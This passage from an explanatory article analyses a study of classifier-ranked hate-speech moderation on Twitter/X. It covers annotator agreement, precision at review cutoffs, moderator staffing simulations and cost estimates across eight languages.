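| Spanish | 0.36 | 97 | 0.28 | 87 |
| Portuguese | 0.38 | 32 | 0.21 | 197 |
| German | 0.62 | 74 | 0.12 | 49 |
| English | 0.42 | 58 | 0.11 | 57 |
| Arabic | 0.43 | 76 | 0.08 | 32 |
| Indonesian | 0.43 | 37 | 0.08 | 65 |
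| Turkish | 0.65 | 151 | 0.02 | 4 |

Annotators agreed most in Turkish, where the ranking was worst, and least in Spanish, where it was second best. Across the eight languages, the correlation between kappa and average precision is about −0.4. With so few languages, that could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that high agreement predicts a good ranking. Some of the average precisions are also uncertain, especially the Portuguese one, which depends on 32 hateful tweets.

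No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. The rankings were still useful, because about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. To convert this into precision, multiply recall by prevalence and divide by the share of the list that reviewers read:

0.50 × 0.0029 / 0.032 = 0.046

A moderator reading the top 3.2% would therefore find one hateful tweet in about 22, compared with one in 340 at random. In the running example, a moderator using a classifier this good would have to read 3,200 items to find 150 of the 300 violations.

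The same reasoning gives an upper bound on precision at the top of the list. In a sample of 30,000 tweets with 88 hateful ones, the average, about 44 of the hateful tweets are in the top 3.2%. Even if all 44 were in the top 0.5%, which has 150 tweets, P@150 would be 0.29. The team found that offensive but permitted tweets made up 38% of that top 0.5% on average, so these outnumbered hateful tweets there, and at least about a third of the tweets were neutral.

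| Share of tweets read | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | At most 50% | At most 29% |
| 3.2% | About 50% | About 4.6% |
| About 7% | 80% | About 2.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.29% |

The third row is derived from the team's staffing simulation, which gives more weight to languages with more tweets. The other rows weight the languages equally.

The failure in Turkish does not show in these averages. Average precision there rounds to 0.02, with 151 hateful tweets to find, so at most about 30 of the top 150 tweets can have been hateful. A perfect ranking would have had hateful tweets in all 150 places.

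The classifiers gave high scores to offensive language, to tweets that quoted or discussed hate, and to some tweets that would have been hateful in another context. Searching for explicit phrases has the same weakness. The team searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases, such as calls to kill all members of a group, and found 90 matches, but only five were real calls for violence.

The results for language models are less conclusive. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision, but the team asked it for yes-or-no answers, so its ranking ability is unknown. Its prompt also counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the annotators' definition required a direct attack or incitement to violence. Some of GPT-5.1's apparent false positives may therefore have been correct under the broader definition in its prompt.

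The open classifiers were the most popular in August 2024, so newer models might rank tweets better. The team also used them without further training, so a company that trained a classifier on its own policy could reasonably expect a better ranking than those in the table.

### How staffing sets the cutoff

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a system in which a classifier ranks each day's tweets and moderators read from the top. The number they can read is:

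tweets read = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day / readings per tweet

The k in precision at top-k is the number of tweets that moderators could review in a day. The researchers assumed that each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three moderators read each tweet, so 30 moderators could review 8,000 tweets a day. That would be about 0.6% of the tweets in German, but less than 0.02% of those in English.

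The team took the number of moderators from X's reported counts for August to October 2023. It assumed that 31% of their work concerned hate, the share of manual decisions about hate in 2024. At this staffing level, the share of hateful tweets that moderators would have read ranged from 1% in Spanish to 25% in German.

Moderators could prevent more exposure than those figures suggest by reading popular tweets first. The simulation ranked tweets by their hate score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus their engagement. With this ranking, moderators would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hate across the six languages for which X gave staff numbers. They would have prevented almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, so nearly all of the reduction came from English, French and German.

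This kind of ranking can work well because the most popular 11% of hateful tweets received 80% of all engagement with hate. But a tweet with no engagement gets a combined score of zero, so moderators would reach it last, however violent it was. This could happen to a direct threat to one person, which might have a single reader and no likes.

The 24.5% figure probably overstates how much engagement moderators could prevent in practice. The simulation ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then counts that same engagement as prevented, even though it would already have happened by the time moderators could use the ranking. Moderators could prevent only later engagement, which early engagement predicts imperfectly.

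The simulation also assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read, which the study's annotators did not. Of the 423 hateful tweets with published votes, 254 (60%) had at least two votes for "hate". If three moderators voted as the annotators did and the majority decided, they would fail to remove 40% of the hateful tweets they read. Prevented exposure would fall from 24.5% to about 15%, assuming popular tweets are as hard to judge as others. In the study, the author's review identified the remaining hateful tweets. The simulation doesn't include such a review, which would also need staff.

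Other assumptions could understate how many tweets the staff could cover. Platforms often have only one person read each item, which would triple coverage, although one person makes more mistakes than a panel. Reading 200 tweets an hour would double coverage. Twitter may also have had more staff in September 2022 than X later reported, because the company cut many jobs in between.

The cost estimates depend heavily on such choices. To prevent 80% of engagement with hate in all eight languages, the company would need about 21,700 moderators, at a cost of 7.9% of its 2021 revenue. If each tweet were read once, at 200 tweets an hour, the cost would be 1.3%. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a different ranking formula and different wages, the main estimate was 2.9% rather than 7.9%. The estimated cost of reading 80% of all hateful tweets changed even more, from 60.6% of revenue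 in the earlier version to 16.6% in the later one. Prioritising popular tweets is cheaper in both versions, by a factor of about twenty in the earlier one and about two in the later one.

### If the team had labelled only the top

If the team had labelled only the top 150 tweets in each language, or 1,200 in all, it would have found many offensive tweets and considerably fewer hateful ones. It might reasonably have concluded that the classifiers confused the two, without knowing that at least half of the hateful tweets ranked lower.

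The team also couldn't have told whether a low P@150 came from a poor ranking or a shortage of hateful tweets. If 15 of the top 150 tweets were hateful in both Portuguese and Turkish, P@150 would be 0.10 for each language, but the top 150 would include 47% of the hateful tweets in Portuguese (15 of 32) and only 10% in Turkish (15 of 151).

A kappa calculated on only the highest-scoring tweets would have been more useful for judging the "hate" labels than one calculated on the whole random sample. If about 29% of those tweets were hateful and 38% offensive, hate would carry around 31% of the weight in Fleiss' kappa, instead of about 3%. Tweets on the disputed boundary between hate and offence would also make up a much larger share. A team that has already labelled a large random sample can calculate this second kappa from its highest-scoring tweets without labelling more.

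Labelling the random samples in the eight languages took 720,000 individual judgements and yielded 706 hateful tweets, or more than 1,000 judgements for each hateful tweet. Labelling a classifier's top 150 tweets in each language would have taken 3,600 judgements, enough to check that classifier's flags. Comparing it with a second classifier at the same cutoff would have taken at most twice as many.
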